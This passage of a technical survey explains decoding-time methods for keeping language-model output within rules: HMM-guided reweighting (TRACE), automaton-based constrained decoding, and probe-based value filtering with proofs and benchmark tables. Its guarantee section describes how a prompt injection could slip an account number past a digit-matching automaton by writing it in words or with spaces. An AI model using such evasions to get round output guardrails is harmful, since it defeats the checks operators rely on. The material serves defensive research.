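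Comparing each method with the GPT-2 score from the same source is fairer, though still rough. On that basis, TRACE reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by 90%, or 94% with sharpening. DExperts reduced it by 75%, PPO by 92% and Quark by 93%. TRACE therefore looks better than DExperts but roughly level with reinforcement learning.

The perplexities have a similar problem. Weng and colleagues cross out the figures for PPO and Quark because they are far below GPT-2's 25.57, and low perplexity combined with low diversity can be a sign of repetitive text. But Lu and colleagues measured GPT-2 at 11.31, which is lower than either PPO or Quark. Human raters in that study also judged Quark's text more fluent than GPT-2's slightly more often than the reverse.

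The comparison with DPO is the most reliable, since Weng and colleagues ran both methods. Without the extra sharpening, TRACE and DPO produced about equally toxic text, but TRACE's text was as varied as GPT-2's, and DPO's was much less varied.

They repeated the test with Gemma-2B on 1,000 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of each set of continuations from 1 to 5.

| Method | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity | Fluency rating |
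|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.359 | 23% | 15.75 | 0.86 | 3.76 |
| DPO | 0.222 | 6% | 14.39 | 0.74 | 3.94 |
| TRACE, HMM from 1 million texts | 0.195 | 3% | 16.78 | 0.86 | Not reported |
| TRACE, HMM from 10 million texts | 0.189 | 2% | 17.68 | 0.86 | 3.72 |

TRACE's text was less toxic than DPO's here and again kept the variety of the original model. However, GPT-4o-mini rated DPO's text the most fluent, which doesn't fit the view that DPO's low perplexity reflects unnatural writing. Weng and colleagues say that HMM quality has a significant effect, but ten times as much training data made little difference. On 1,000 prompts, the drop from 3% to 2% is about ten prompts and could be chance.

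All of these prompts were harmless, and nobody was trying to make the models write something toxic, so the results give little evidence of how TRACE would handle a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

### Personas and combined rules

TRACE needs only new weights for each new attribute, so Weng and colleagues could adapt it to 76 characters, including Abraham Lincoln and Thor. They used about 300 example answers per character, and training took about three seconds for each. On GPT-2 Large, TRACE scored higher for the vast majority of characters than prompting the model to play the role.

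This is weak evidence of good role-play, because the score came from the same classifier that steered the text. GPT-2 is also a poor model for testing written instructions, because its developers did not train it to follow them. A sample answer from Gemma-2B illustrates the effect of single-token weights. When asked how he defines freedom, "Thor" uses vocabulary that fits the character, mentioning Loki, Odin and a mighty Norse god, but the voice fits less well, since he talks about Loki in the third person.

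The test of combined attributes is more convincing. If two rules each have a weight for every token, a program can enforce both by multiplying each token's two weights, without new training. Weng and colleagues used 7,500 prompts to test steering GPT-2 Large towards text that was both political and non-toxic, and a separate classifier scored political content from 0 to 1.

| Steering | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Political score | Perplexity |
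|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 0.169 | 25.74 |
| Non-toxic only | 2.6% | 0.168 | 27.33 |
| Political only | 24.4% | 0.333 | 29.32 |
| Both | 2.7% | 0.344 | 29.71 |
| Both, with political steering sharpened | 2.4% | 0.516 | 32.78 |

Adding the second attribute did not weaken the first. But the two did not conflict much in this data, so the test doesn't show what happens when obeying one rule makes it harder to obey another. A firm could combine rules in the same way, such as one against revealing passwords and one against promising payments, if single-token weights can express each rule.

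### When the HMM predicts the wrong endings

TRACE's calculation is exact for the HMM but not for the language model. In the first version of the invoice example, the correct compliance probability after "will" was 0.1. If the HMM overestimated how often "will" leads to "not be made", it might give 0.5 instead. The gate would then lower the probability of "will" to only 45% instead of 14%. The gate could still correct the reply at later tokens, but only if the HMM's predictions were better there.

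The HMM is a poor predictor partly because it retains so little of the prefix. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same research group, gives an example. After "they fired the coach after just one", the next word is more likely to be "season" or "game" than if the sentence were about an employee, but a standard HMM gives almost the same probabilities in both cases.

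They also prove that the information the prefix can provide about the rest of the text is at most the logarithm of the number of hidden states. For 4,096 states, this is 12 bits, while identifying a single token out of 50,000 takes almost 16. In the invoice example, the HMM could not carry forward the sender's name, the amount and the owner's instructions.

The training texts can add to the problem. Deng, Kung and Peng (2025) note in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* that earlier HMMs of this kind were trained on texts that the language model wrote without a prompt. Weng and colleagues also trained their HMM on unprompted texts. Such texts may have little in common with replies to business mail, so a firm would do better to train the HMM on its assistant's own replies.

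The follow-up method, called LTLA, improves the forward pass. A small trained layer estimates the HMM's current state from the language model's hidden state, which reflects the whole prefix. The HMM then updates this estimate for each candidate token. The backward pass is unchanged, so the program can still reuse its results. The 12-bit limit remains, but the better estimate reduced the HMM's perplexity by 10% to 15% overall and by 60% for the next token.

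The effect on toxicity was much smaller. On GPT-2 Large, the average highest score fell from 0.163 to 0.152, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 1.6% to 1.5%. The extra time rose to 14%. There may have been little toxicity left to remove, or the single-token weights may have become the main limit. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

LTLA also worked on longer texts. With continuations of 1,000 tokens and an HMM that looked 128 tokens ahead, the average highest toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156 and perplexity barely changed. On Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that describes images, LTLA lowered the highest toxicity from 0.249 to 0.188, while a written instruction to avoid hateful language lowered it to 0.224.

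The largest models in both papers have about 2 billion parameters, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. There seems to be no published test of TRACE on a larger model. A larger model can follow longer and more complicated contexts, so a 4,096-state HMM may imitate it less well. A gate like TRACE might not need full access to a hosted model, though. Liu and colleagues applied DExperts to a version of GPT-3 whose provider revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation still fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. TRACE also reweights the model's probabilities, but a developer using it would first need to buy millions of sample texts.

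### What single-token weights cannot express

Even if the hidden Markov model imitated the language model perfectly, the classifier would still be flawed. Suppose "password" has weight 0.2 and all other words have weight 1. "Send your password" and "never send your password" then both get a grade of 0.2. Changing the weight of "never" cannot raise the warning's grade above the scam's, because the grade is the product of the word weights and no weight can exceed 1.

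The HMM does not solve this either. Its hidden states affect which tokens are likely to come next, but not each token's weight. In the worked example, "pay" has a weight of 0.1 in both "we will pay this invoice" and "we will not pay this invoice". The gate would favour a refusal that avoids the word, such as "this needs the owner's approval". That is harmless here, but if a bank's assistant had to warn customers about scams, the gate would steer it away from the words it needs most.

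A text's grade can also fall with length, even if nothing in the text is wrong. If every token had a weight of 0.999, a 20-token text would get a grade of 0.98 and a 600-token reply 0.55. This matters little for reweighting, because it lowers all candidates' grades by nearly the same factor, but it would matter for a gate that removes tokens below a fixed compliance probability.

Weng and colleagues measured how much worse the simple classifier performs than a neural one. For toxicity, its cross-entropy against the Perspective scores (a measure of error) was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for the neural classifier. For political content, the errors were 0.0064 and 0.0003. The gap for toxicity is large even though much toxic language is recognisable from single words. Whether a message commits the firm to a payment depends even more on how the words combine.

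Weng and colleagues reply that exact look-ahead with a crude classifier can work better than cruder look-ahead with a good classifier, citing TRACE's lead over GeDi and FUDGE. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the GeDi and FUDGE scores come from earlier papers. GeDi did worse than TRACE even when each is compared with its own baseline, but the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute this to exact look-ahead. Weng and colleagues also suggest richer classifiers that would still allow exact calculation, but leave them to future work.

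Another approach keeps the neural classifier and approximates the look-ahead. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives "he's got some attitude!" as a phrase whose tone does not come from any one word. For each likely next token, the method drafts one ending with a smaller model and scores it with the full classifier. It then estimates the average score of similar endings from how the score would change if the words changed slightly.

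They tested this on Llama-3.2 1B with 400 prompts, half of them toxic. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic text in ten fell from 37.25% to 0.25%. Choosing the best of several finished drafts reduced it only to 2.75%. As with the personas, the classifier that steered the text also scored it, and they did not compare the method with TRACE.

If a rule depends on word order and can be written down exactly, an HMM can still calculate with it by using an automaton to track the relevant words so far.

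## Enforcing written rules with an automaton and a hidden Markov model

A program can check some policies exactly, without a classifier. Two examples are "never output an account number" and "include a warning before any payment link". Single-token weights cannot express the warning rule, because a link is acceptable only after the warning. A finite automaton can express it, and an HMM can then estimate the probability that the output complies.

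### A rule as a finite automaton

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states. It starts in one and moves to the next state after each token. It accepts a text if it ends in a state its designer chose as accepting, and otherwise rejects the text.

Suppose the firm's assistant also sends payment reminders to customers, and the owner wants the words "Beware scams" to appear before any payment link. If each word and each link is a single token, an automaton with four states can represent this rule.

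| State | Reply so far | Where the next token leads |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarned (start) | No warning and no link | "Beware" leads to Half-warned, a link to Violated, anything else back to Unwarned |
| Half-warned | The last token was "Beware" | "scams" leads to Warned, "Beware" back to Half-warned, a link to Violated, anything else to Unwarned |
| Warned | The full warning came before any link | Every token leads back to Warned |
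| Violated | A link came before the warning | Every token leads back to Violated |

The first three states are accepting, since a reply without a link also obeys the rule. The automaton rejects "Pay here: [link]. Beware scams" because the warning comes after the link.

A longer warning needs more states, roughly one per token. The account number rule could use 11 states to count digits in a row, and ten in a row would break the rule. To enforce both rules, a program can run the two automata side by side and treat each pair of states as one state, which gives at most 44 states. Programs can also combine rules with "or" and "not".

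Real tokens complicate this because one token can contain several digits, and the same word can usually be split into tokens in more than one way. If the automaton covers only the usual split, the model can break the rule by using another. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, built an automaton for SQL, a database query language, that had about 8,000 states when it read characters and about 32,000 when it read tokens.

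### Masking and its bias

The usual way to enforce such a rule is masking. Before the model generates each token, a program removes every candidate that would make the rule impossible to follow and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. According to Dang and colleagues, the common open-source tools work this way, and providers such as OpenAI use constrained decoding in their products.

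In the payment example, masking blocks links until the warning is complete, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to write a sensible reply that complies. Suppose a reminder begins with "Pay here:" 90% of the time and "Beware scams" 10% of the time. After "Pay here:", the model writes a link 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it writes something odd, such as "soon", and never adds a link. After "Beware scams", it always gives the link.

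| Reply | Model's own probability | With masking | Correct probability given the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay here:" and a link | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| "Pay here:" and odd text | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
| "Beware scams" and a link | 10% | 10% | 92% |

Masking allows "Pay here:" because the reply could still end in a way that complies with the rule. It then blocks the link, so only the odd text can follow. Nine in ten replies are useless, although all of them comply with the rule.

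The same thing happens in practice. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, required the same keyword to appear before and after the word "and". A model with masking wrote a good sentence that did not yet meet this requirement, then repeated the word "end" dozens of times and finally added "and uses" near the length limit.

Masking can also fail to enforce a rule that requires something to appear. If every reply must contain a warning, the model can keep generating other text until it runs out of tokens. In Dang and colleagues' example, a model writing structured data keeps opening brackets, which the mask allows at each step, and reaches the limit before closing them.

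A stricter mask prevents this by removing any token after which the reply could no longer comply within the remaining tokens. In *TRIDENT*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2025) calculate the fewest tokens needed to get from each state to an accepting state. If a reply must mention "cat" (one token) and "politician" (three tokens), the start state is five tokens from acceptance, counting the end marker. The program removes a token if it leads to a state that needs more tokens than are left. It also raises the scores of tokens that bring the automaton closer to acceptance, and raises them more as the limit approaches.

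TRIDENT works without an HMM and accepts rules in a logic that includes "until", so a rule such as "no link until a warning" is easy to write. All its outputs complied in tests on keyword sentences and image sequences. However, the distance to acceptance is not a probability, and the shortest way to comply may be very unlikely under the model.

### Running the automaton and the HMM together

TRACE corrects the bias by reweighting the tokens with Bayes' rule. In the payment example, the compliance probability after "Pay here:" is 0.01, so the weight of that opening falls from 0.9 to 0.009. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 then gives the opening its correct probability of 8%.

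To estimate the compliance probability, a program runs the automaton and the HMM together. The HMM's hidden state determines which tokens are likely to follow, and the automaton's state determines what those tokens would do to the rule. Let $B_k(z,s)$ be the probability of ending in an accepting state after $k$ more tokens, if the HMM is in state $z$ and the automaton in state $s$. With no tokens left, $B_0(z,s)$ is 1 if $s$ is accepting and 0 otherwise. For longer endings,

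$$B_k(z,s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_x p(x \mid z')\; B_{k-1}\big(z', \delta(s,x)\big),$$

where $\delta(s,x)$ is the state that the automaton moves to from $s$ after token $x$. This is the backward pass from TRACE with an automaton state in place of the token weights.

This example uses the transition probabilities of the two-state HMM that illustrated TRACE (0.9 for staying in A and 0.8 for staying in B) and treats the warning as one token to keep the sums short. State A emits the warning with probability 0.2 and a link with probability 0.05. For state B, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.6. The compliance probability is 1 once the warning has appeared and 0 after a violation. The table gives the values for a reply that contains neither.

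| Tokens left | From A, unwarned | From B, unwarned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895 | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.510 |
| 2 | 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.75 × 0.895) + 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.35 × 0.510) = 0.807 | 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.75 × 0.895) + 0.8 × (0.05 + 0.35 × 0.510) = 0.357 |

An unwarned reply with one token left complies unless that token is a link. With two left, it complies if the next token is the warning, or if the next token is neutral and the last is not a link. The gate therefore steers an unwarned reply away from B, where links are common, but does not change a warned reply.

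The amount of computation is proportional to $nmh^2$ for a reply of $n$ tokens, an HMM with $h$ hidden states, and an automaton with $m$ transitions. Tokens that move the automaton between the same two states count as one transition, because the program can add up their probabilities in advance. The four-state warning automaton has nine transitions, so with 4,096 hidden states and 200 tokens, the calculation takes about 30 billion multiplications. A modern graphics card can do this in well under a second, and the program does it only once for each rule and reply length.

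If a token makes compliance impossible, its compliance probability is exactly zero, so the model never writes it. This guarantee doesn't depend on how well the HMM imitates the language model. A poor HMM affects only the choice among permitted tokens.

### From keywords to any finite automaton

Zhang and colleagues introduced this use of an HMM in 2023 with their system GeLaTo. GeLaTo handled only one kind of rule, that certain keywords must appear in some form, and it needed an algorithm written specifically for that kind of rule.

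*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to any deterministic finite automaton, in which each token leads to exactly one next state. The researchers tested their system, Ctrl-G, on story editing with a 7-billion-parameter model and an HMM of about 2 billion parameters. The text had to contain given phrases, stay within a given length or both. Ctrl-G met these requirements every time, while GPT-4 met them in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the task.

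Human raters scored the writing out of 5 without knowing the rules. In the story continuation task, 92% of Ctrl-G's outputs followed the rules and scored above 3, compared with 56% of GPT-4's. GPT-4's prose scored higher on average (4.40 versus 4.08), so Ctrl-G's advantage came from compliance.

Outputs can comply perfectly with a rule even when their quality has dropped sharply. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* tested Ctrl-G on school maths problems, where the answer had to follow a set phrase. With Llama-3.1-8B, every output had the right format, but only 61.6% of the answers were correct, compared with 82.3% when the researchers just asked for the format in the prompt. Their own method reached 85.2% with an HMM trained on the model's responses to instructions. The two Qwen models tested did about as well with Ctrl-G as with a prompt, so the loss of accuracy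 depends on the model.

The same paper describes a way to reduce the HMM's computation about 13-fold by keeping only the 200 most probable of its 4,096 hidden states at each step. This retains over 98% of the full method's performance.

### Adding probabilities to a strict mask

Dang and colleagues tested the strict guarantee with and without guidance from an HMM. Their globally constrained decoding uses only a strict mask like TRIDENT's, computed by a backward pass over the automaton that records only whether acceptance is possible. Their probabilistic version adds HMM probabilities to choose among the tokens the mask allows.

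HMM guidance introduces its own bias because the HMM only approximates the language model. Dang and colleagues correct for this with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several replies in parallel. After each token, the program gives more weight to replies that the gate proposed less often than it should have, and less weight to those it proposed too often. It then draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so high-weight partial replies are copied and low-weight ones are dropped. With enough parallel replies, the results approach the language model's own distribution over compliant text, and a better gate needs fewer replies to get close.

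In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B had to turn 1,000 requests into function calls (also known as tool calls). The same model also wrote SQL queries for 500 questions. The table gives slowdowns relative to unconstrained generation on the function-call test.

| Method | Valid function calls, 4 replies | Correct SQL, 1 reply | Correct SQL, 4 replies | Correct SQL, 8 replies | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
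| Ordinary mask | 95.3% | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 times |
| Strict mask | 100% | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% | 1.10 times |
| Strict mask and HMM | 100% | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 3.1 to 10.2 times |

The guarantee comes entirely from the strict mask, which adds almost no time. With an ordinary mask, nearly 5% of function calls were invalid, and generating 16 parallel replies instead of 4 hardly helped.

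The benefit of the HMM is less clear. With 16 parallel replies, it produced the right function call in about 71.5% of cases, compared with 69.7% for the ordinary mask. Some of that gain must come from the strict mask. On SQL with eight replies, the two strict methods were level. With a single reply, which is what most assistants write, the HMM version had the lowest score of the three. Dang and colleagues expected a lower score with one reply because nothing corrects the HMM's errors. Differences of two points on 500 questions could also be due to chance.

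Raising the number of hidden states in the HMM from 1,024 to 16,384 changed function-call accuracy with 16 replies by only 0.1 points, but increased the slowdown from about 3 times to 10 times. An operator who only needs valid output could therefore use the strict mask alone. The HMM matters more when a rule often makes the model write awkward text, as in the payment example.

### Rules that need too many states

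Some simple rules need enormous deterministic automata. Suppose the firm has 20 approved suppliers, and a reply must name the same supplier before and after the payment link. A deterministic automaton needs a separate state for each set of suppliers that could have appeared before the link, and there are more than a million such sets.

A nondeterministic automaton can move to several states after the same token, and it accepts a text if at least one path ends in an accepting state. For the supplier rule, each path follows one supplier, so about 42 states are enough. When Dang and colleagues tried to build a deterministic version of their token-level SQL automaton, the computer ran out of memory.

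But a reply that names two suppliers on both sides of the link has two accepting paths, so a sum over paths counts it twice. Counting every text exactly once is intractable in general. Dang and colleagues leave the double counting in and rely on the parallel replies to correct it.

Sun and Meel approximate the count with random samples. Their method, NFA-LM, works backwards from the end of the reply and stores sample endings for each pair of automaton and HMM states. When several paths accept the same ending, it keeps only the copy from one designated path, so it counts each ending once.

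Sun and Meel prove three results about an operator's chosen error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$. First, for any given text, the following holds at every prefix with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,C_{\text{hmm}} \le \hat C \le (1+\varepsilon)\,C_{\text{hmm}},$$

where $C_{\text{hmm}}$ is the HMM's exact compliance probability and $\hat C$ is the estimate. Also with probability at least $1-\delta$, the distribution of complete replies differs from exact HMM guidance by at most $n\varepsilon$ in total variation. This is the largest difference in the probability that the two methods give to any set of replies, and it cannot exceed 1. Finally, for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and an automaton with $m$ states, the running time is at most proportional to

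$$V n^2 m^3 h^2 \varepsilon^{-2} \log(nmh) \log(1/\delta).$$

The bound on complete replies rules out nothing at the experiments' settings, where $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 64 tokens give $n\varepsilon = 6.4$. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 would require an $\varepsilon$ 64 times smaller, which would increase the time bound about 4,000-fold. In practice, the estimates were much more accurate than the theorem requires. The worst error was about 0.3% across the 232 of 500 cases where Sun and Meel could calculate the exact answer, though these were probably the easier cases.

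All 500 cases were rules about keyword patterns, such as "some keyword appears an even number of times". The automata had at most 50 states, and replies had at most 64 tokens. Each method had 256 seconds per case, and GPT-5.6 Luna graded the compliant outputs from 1 to 4. The table shows the results for Gemma-4-E2B.

| Method | Compliant output in time | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
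| Prompt only | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Ordinary mask (XGrammar) | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

NFA-LM wrote much better text than masking and finished every case, but it took 28.5 seconds for a reply of at most 64 tokens, which is too slow for a chat assistant. Its HMM also had only 128 hidden states. Ctrl-G's text was higher in quality, more likely because it finished mainly the cases with smaller automata than because its calculation is exact. Sun and Meel attribute the difference to the exact calculation, but the measured errors in NFA-LM's estimates were tiny.

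The theorems bound how far the estimate can be from the HMM's answer, but not how far the HMM can be from the language model. Sun and Meel acknowledge this gap.

A finite automaton can't check other rules unless the text has a maximum length. For example, checking that every bracket closes in the right order requires a stack, a list that grows and shrinks as brackets open and close. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, show how to calculate the HMM's compliance probability exactly for automata with a stack. The calculation takes polynomial time in the length of the text, whereas converting the rule to a finite automaton can take exponential time.

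So far this is mainly a theoretical result. Scribner and colleagues checked the method on bracket sequences of up to ten tokens with two-state HMMs, and its results matched a count of every possible ending. The number of stored results grows with the square of the number of hidden states. With 4,096 hidden states and 128 tokens, even the simplest stack automaton would need to store about 2 billion numbers. The method also doesn't yet handle language-model tokens that don't line up with the symbols in the rule.

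### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds even if a prompt injection steers the model toward forbidden tokens, because a separate program removes them. A classifier offers no such guarantee, because an attacker can search for wording that it scores as safe.

But the guarantee covers only what the automaton describes. If the account number rule matches ten digits in a row, the model can still write the number in words or put spaces between the digits, and an injection could ask it to. Masking can make this more likely, since it blocks the usual form and the model must continue some other way. The designer can add spaces and number words to the automaton, but cannot list every way to encode the number.

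The warning rule has the same weakness. "Beware scams, but this link is safe" satisfies the automaton but defeats the purpose of the warning. The rule can also be too strict. If the model writes "Watch out for fraud" instead of the required words, the gate blocks the link, which is a false intervention. A ten-digit order number would also cause a false intervention.

None of these papers tested a safety policy. Their experiments covered keywords, text length, answer formats, function calls, SQL, brackets and image sequences. Zhang and colleagues mention banning offensive words as future work, and Dang and colleagues cite toxic content only as a reason to want constraints. The function-call test is the closest to the firm's problem, but it measured whether the model wrote the call the user's request needed. It did not include an attacker or a call the model should have refused.

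## Filtering tokens by the probability of a safe ending

An automaton can only enforce an exactly specified rule, and "Do not help with a fraud" is not one. Almost any opening could still lead to an acceptable reply, so a strict mask, which removes a token only if it makes compliance impossible, would remove almost nothing. Value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead removes a token if the estimated probability of compliance after it is below a threshold $c$. A small network computes this estimate from the model's hidden states, whereas TRACE uses a hidden Markov model.

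### Removing tokens or reweighting them

The filtered model draws each token from

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}\{C(x_{\le t}) \ge c\}}{Z},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the token passes and 0 if it fails, and $Z$ is the total probability of the tokens that pass. The passing tokens keep their relative probabilities. Einbinder and colleagues prove that no other distribution over these tokens is closer to the base model's in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

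Two older methods use a similar score to favour some tokens rather than to remove any. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda C}$ and rescales. Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves the model unmodified, and larger values favour safe tokens more. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes the $k$ most likely tokens, adds $w$ times a reward to the model's own score for each, and in its main version picks the token with the highest total.

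The table applies a hard cut and the exponential formula to two steps. The first three tokens are from the reply to the stranger's invoice. The last three could begin a message to a regular customer, where every option is fine. The setting $\lambda = 10$ is the strongest that Einbinder and colleagues tested.

| Next token | Compliance probability | Base model | Hard cut, $c = 0.5$ | Exponential, $\lambda = 10$ |
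|---|---|---|---|---|
| "will" | 0.10 | 60% | 0% | 0.04% |
| "needs" | 0.90 | 30% | 75% | 65% |
| "cannot" | 0.95 | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| "Dear" | 0.90 | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| "Hello" | 0.95 | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| "Thanks" | 0.99 | 20% | 20% | 33% |

Both methods remove "will", but the exponential formula also changes the greeting because it responds to small differences between tokens that are all safe. A weaker setting would barely change the greeting, but it would also have little effect on the invoice. At $\lambda = 0.2$, "will" still has a probability of 56%.

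The additive method has a similar problem. Khanov and colleagues used it to raise the average reward on HH-RLHF, a collection of chat prompts, by about 20% compared with always taking the most likely token. But when $w$ was too large, replies fitted their prompts less well, and eventually the reward fell too.

### Drawing a token that passes

To avoid scoring every possible token, the program draws tokens from the base model until one passes:

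1. It draws one token, adds it to the prefix and runs the model.
2. The small network turns the resulting hidden state into an estimate of the compliance probability.
3. If the estimate is at least $c$, the program keeps the token and moves on to the next position.
4. If not, it draws 39 more candidates and keeps the first one that passes.
5. If all 40 fail, it keeps the one with the highest estimate.

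The first token to pass follows exactly the distribution in the formula above, so the program never has to calculate $Z$. When the first draw passes, the check adds little computation, because the model uses the same hidden state to predict the following token. In tests on HH-RLHF, speed fell from 69 tokens a second with a lenient threshold to 45 with a very strict one.

The last step is a fallback that allows tokens the filter should have removed. All 40 draws fail only 1.5% of the time if passing tokens have a total probability of 10%, but 67% of the time if they have a total probability of 1%.

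Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact compliance probabilities and no fallback, the filtered model is at least as likely as the base model to answer any given prompt safely. They also prove that every reply in progress has a probability of at least $c$, the threshold, of ending safely, so a threshold of 0.8 would mean that at least 80% of replies were safe. The proof works backwards from the end of the reply. At each position, removing the tokens below the threshold can only raise the average compliance probability of those that remain.

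In practice, the floor can fail because the network can overestimate a token's probability of a safe ending and because the fallback emits tokens that failed the check. With moderate thresholds, the fallback occurred in about 5% of replies. With the strictest threshold on HH-RLHF, it occurred in 68%, and raising the number of draws from 10 to 80 made almost no difference. This suggests that no likely token would have passed, rather than that sampling happened to miss one.

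With exact probabilities, the program could get stuck only if the prompt itself started below the threshold. A prefix's compliance probability is the average over its possible next tokens, so at least one of those tokens must have a compliance probability at least as high as the prefix's. Estimates don't always follow this rule, so the program can get stuck at any point in a reply.

### How errors in the estimate matter

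The hard cut ignores errors that do not move a token across the threshold. Suppose each estimate can be wrong by up to $\eta$. For exponential reweighting, Einbinder and colleagues show that the next-token distribution can change by as much as

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda\eta}{2}\right)$$

in total variation. With $\lambda = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this is 0.46. With a hard cut at 0.5, errors of this size would change nothing in the invoice example, since no token's compliance probability is within 0.1 of the threshold.

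With a cut at 0.85, the same error could remove "needs", which has three quarters of the remaining probability. The distribution would then change by 0.75, more than under exponential reweighting. The hard cut is more robust only if few plausible tokens are close to the threshold.

A further proof compares the two methods directly, for a step where the average compliance probability is below $c$. It assumes that compliance probability is underestimated for tokens above the threshold and overestimated for tokens below it. Let $M$ be the probability that the filter picks a token whose true compliance probability is below $c$, and $P$ the probability that exponential reweighting picks one whose true compliance probability is above $c$. If $M + P$ is less than 1, the filter's choice has a higher compliance probability on average, by at least $2\eta(1 - M - P)$. This condition is again easier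 to meet if few tokens are near the threshold.

### Why safe replies rarely dip low

A false intervention happens when the compliance probability of a reply that would have ended safely drops below $c$ at some token. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this can happen.

Suppose the base model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, so that out of 1,000 replies, 900 are safe and 100 are not. Let $c$ be 0.5. When a reply's probability of a safe ending falls below 0.5, the reply is more likely than not to end unsafely, so at least half of the replies that fall below 0.5 must be unsafe. Only 100 replies are unsafe, so at most 200 can fall below 0.5, and at most 100 of those are safe. The filter therefore disturbs at most 100 of the 900 safe replies, or 11%.

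In general, if $p$ is the compliance probability before the reply begins, then

$$P(\text{false intervention} \mid \text{safe reply}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right],$$

where the average is over the prompts behind safe replies. The formal proof uses the fact that the true compliance probability is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. In the invoice example, it was 0.425 after "Thank you, the payment", and the average after one more token was also 0.425. It can rise or fall along a single reply, but it has no tendency to do either.

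Among replies that end safely, the current odds of a bad ending divided by the starting odds are also a martingale. This ratio starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches $m$ is at most $1/m$. With $p = 0.9$, the odds of a bad ending start at 1 to 9. If the compliance probability falls to 0.5, the odds become 1 to 1, which is nine times higher, so at most one in nine safe replies will ever fall that low.

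| Compliance probability at the start | Limit at $c = 0.3$ | Limit at $c = 0.5$ | Limit at $c = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.4% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 11% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 43% | None |
| 0.5 | 43% | None | None |

"None" means the formula gives 100% or more, so it sets no limit. The bound is strong for prompts the model nearly always handles well and weak for risky ones. False interventions matter less in a risky context, which is one reason an operator might set $c$ from a separate risk score.

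For a mixture of prompts, the average is the overall share of unsafe replies divided by the share of safe ones, because each prompt produces safe replies in proportion to $p$, which cancels the $p$ in the denominator. If a model answers safely 84% of the time, the average is 16/84, or 0.19, and a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 19% of safe replies.

### A probe as the estimator

All of this assumes exact compliance probabilities. Einbinder and colleagues estimate them with a probe, a three-layer network that maps the model's hidden state after each token to one number. To train it, they had the model write 16 or 24 replies to each of 5,000 prompts per dataset. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, labelled the finished replies safe or unsafe. Each token gets the label of its whole reply, as in FUDGE, and an extra penalty discourages jumps in the estimate between neighbouring tokens.

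The probe ranks replies well, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.96 in every quarter of the reply on all three datasets. However, it was about as accurate in the first quarter as in the last. This may be because a model usually commits early to refusing or helping, or because the probe mostly reflects the prompt, like the first version of HaloGuard 2.0. The AUROC can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because it compares replies to different prompts. The filter has the harder task of telling apart two tokens that could follow the same prefix.

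The estimates are also poorly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. The training method causes some of this error by giving mistakes on unsafe replies a weight of 0.7 and mistakes on safe ones a weight of 0.3. With those weights, even a perfectly trained probe would output 0.79 where 90% of replies end safely. The method also gives extra weight to hard examples, which distorts the estimates further.

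The estimates are not true probabilities, so they are not a martingale and the bound no longer applies. An operator who set $c$ to 0.5 would not know how many safe replies the gate would disturb.

### Restoring a guarantee with calibration data

The remedy is the procedure in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which works for any estimator, however inaccurate. Suppose an operator wants the filter to intervene in at most 5% of safe replies and has 99 safe replies that were not used to train the probe. For each reply, a program records the lowest estimate at any token, which determines whether the filter would have intervened. It then sorts the 99 minimums and sets $c$ to the fifth lowest.

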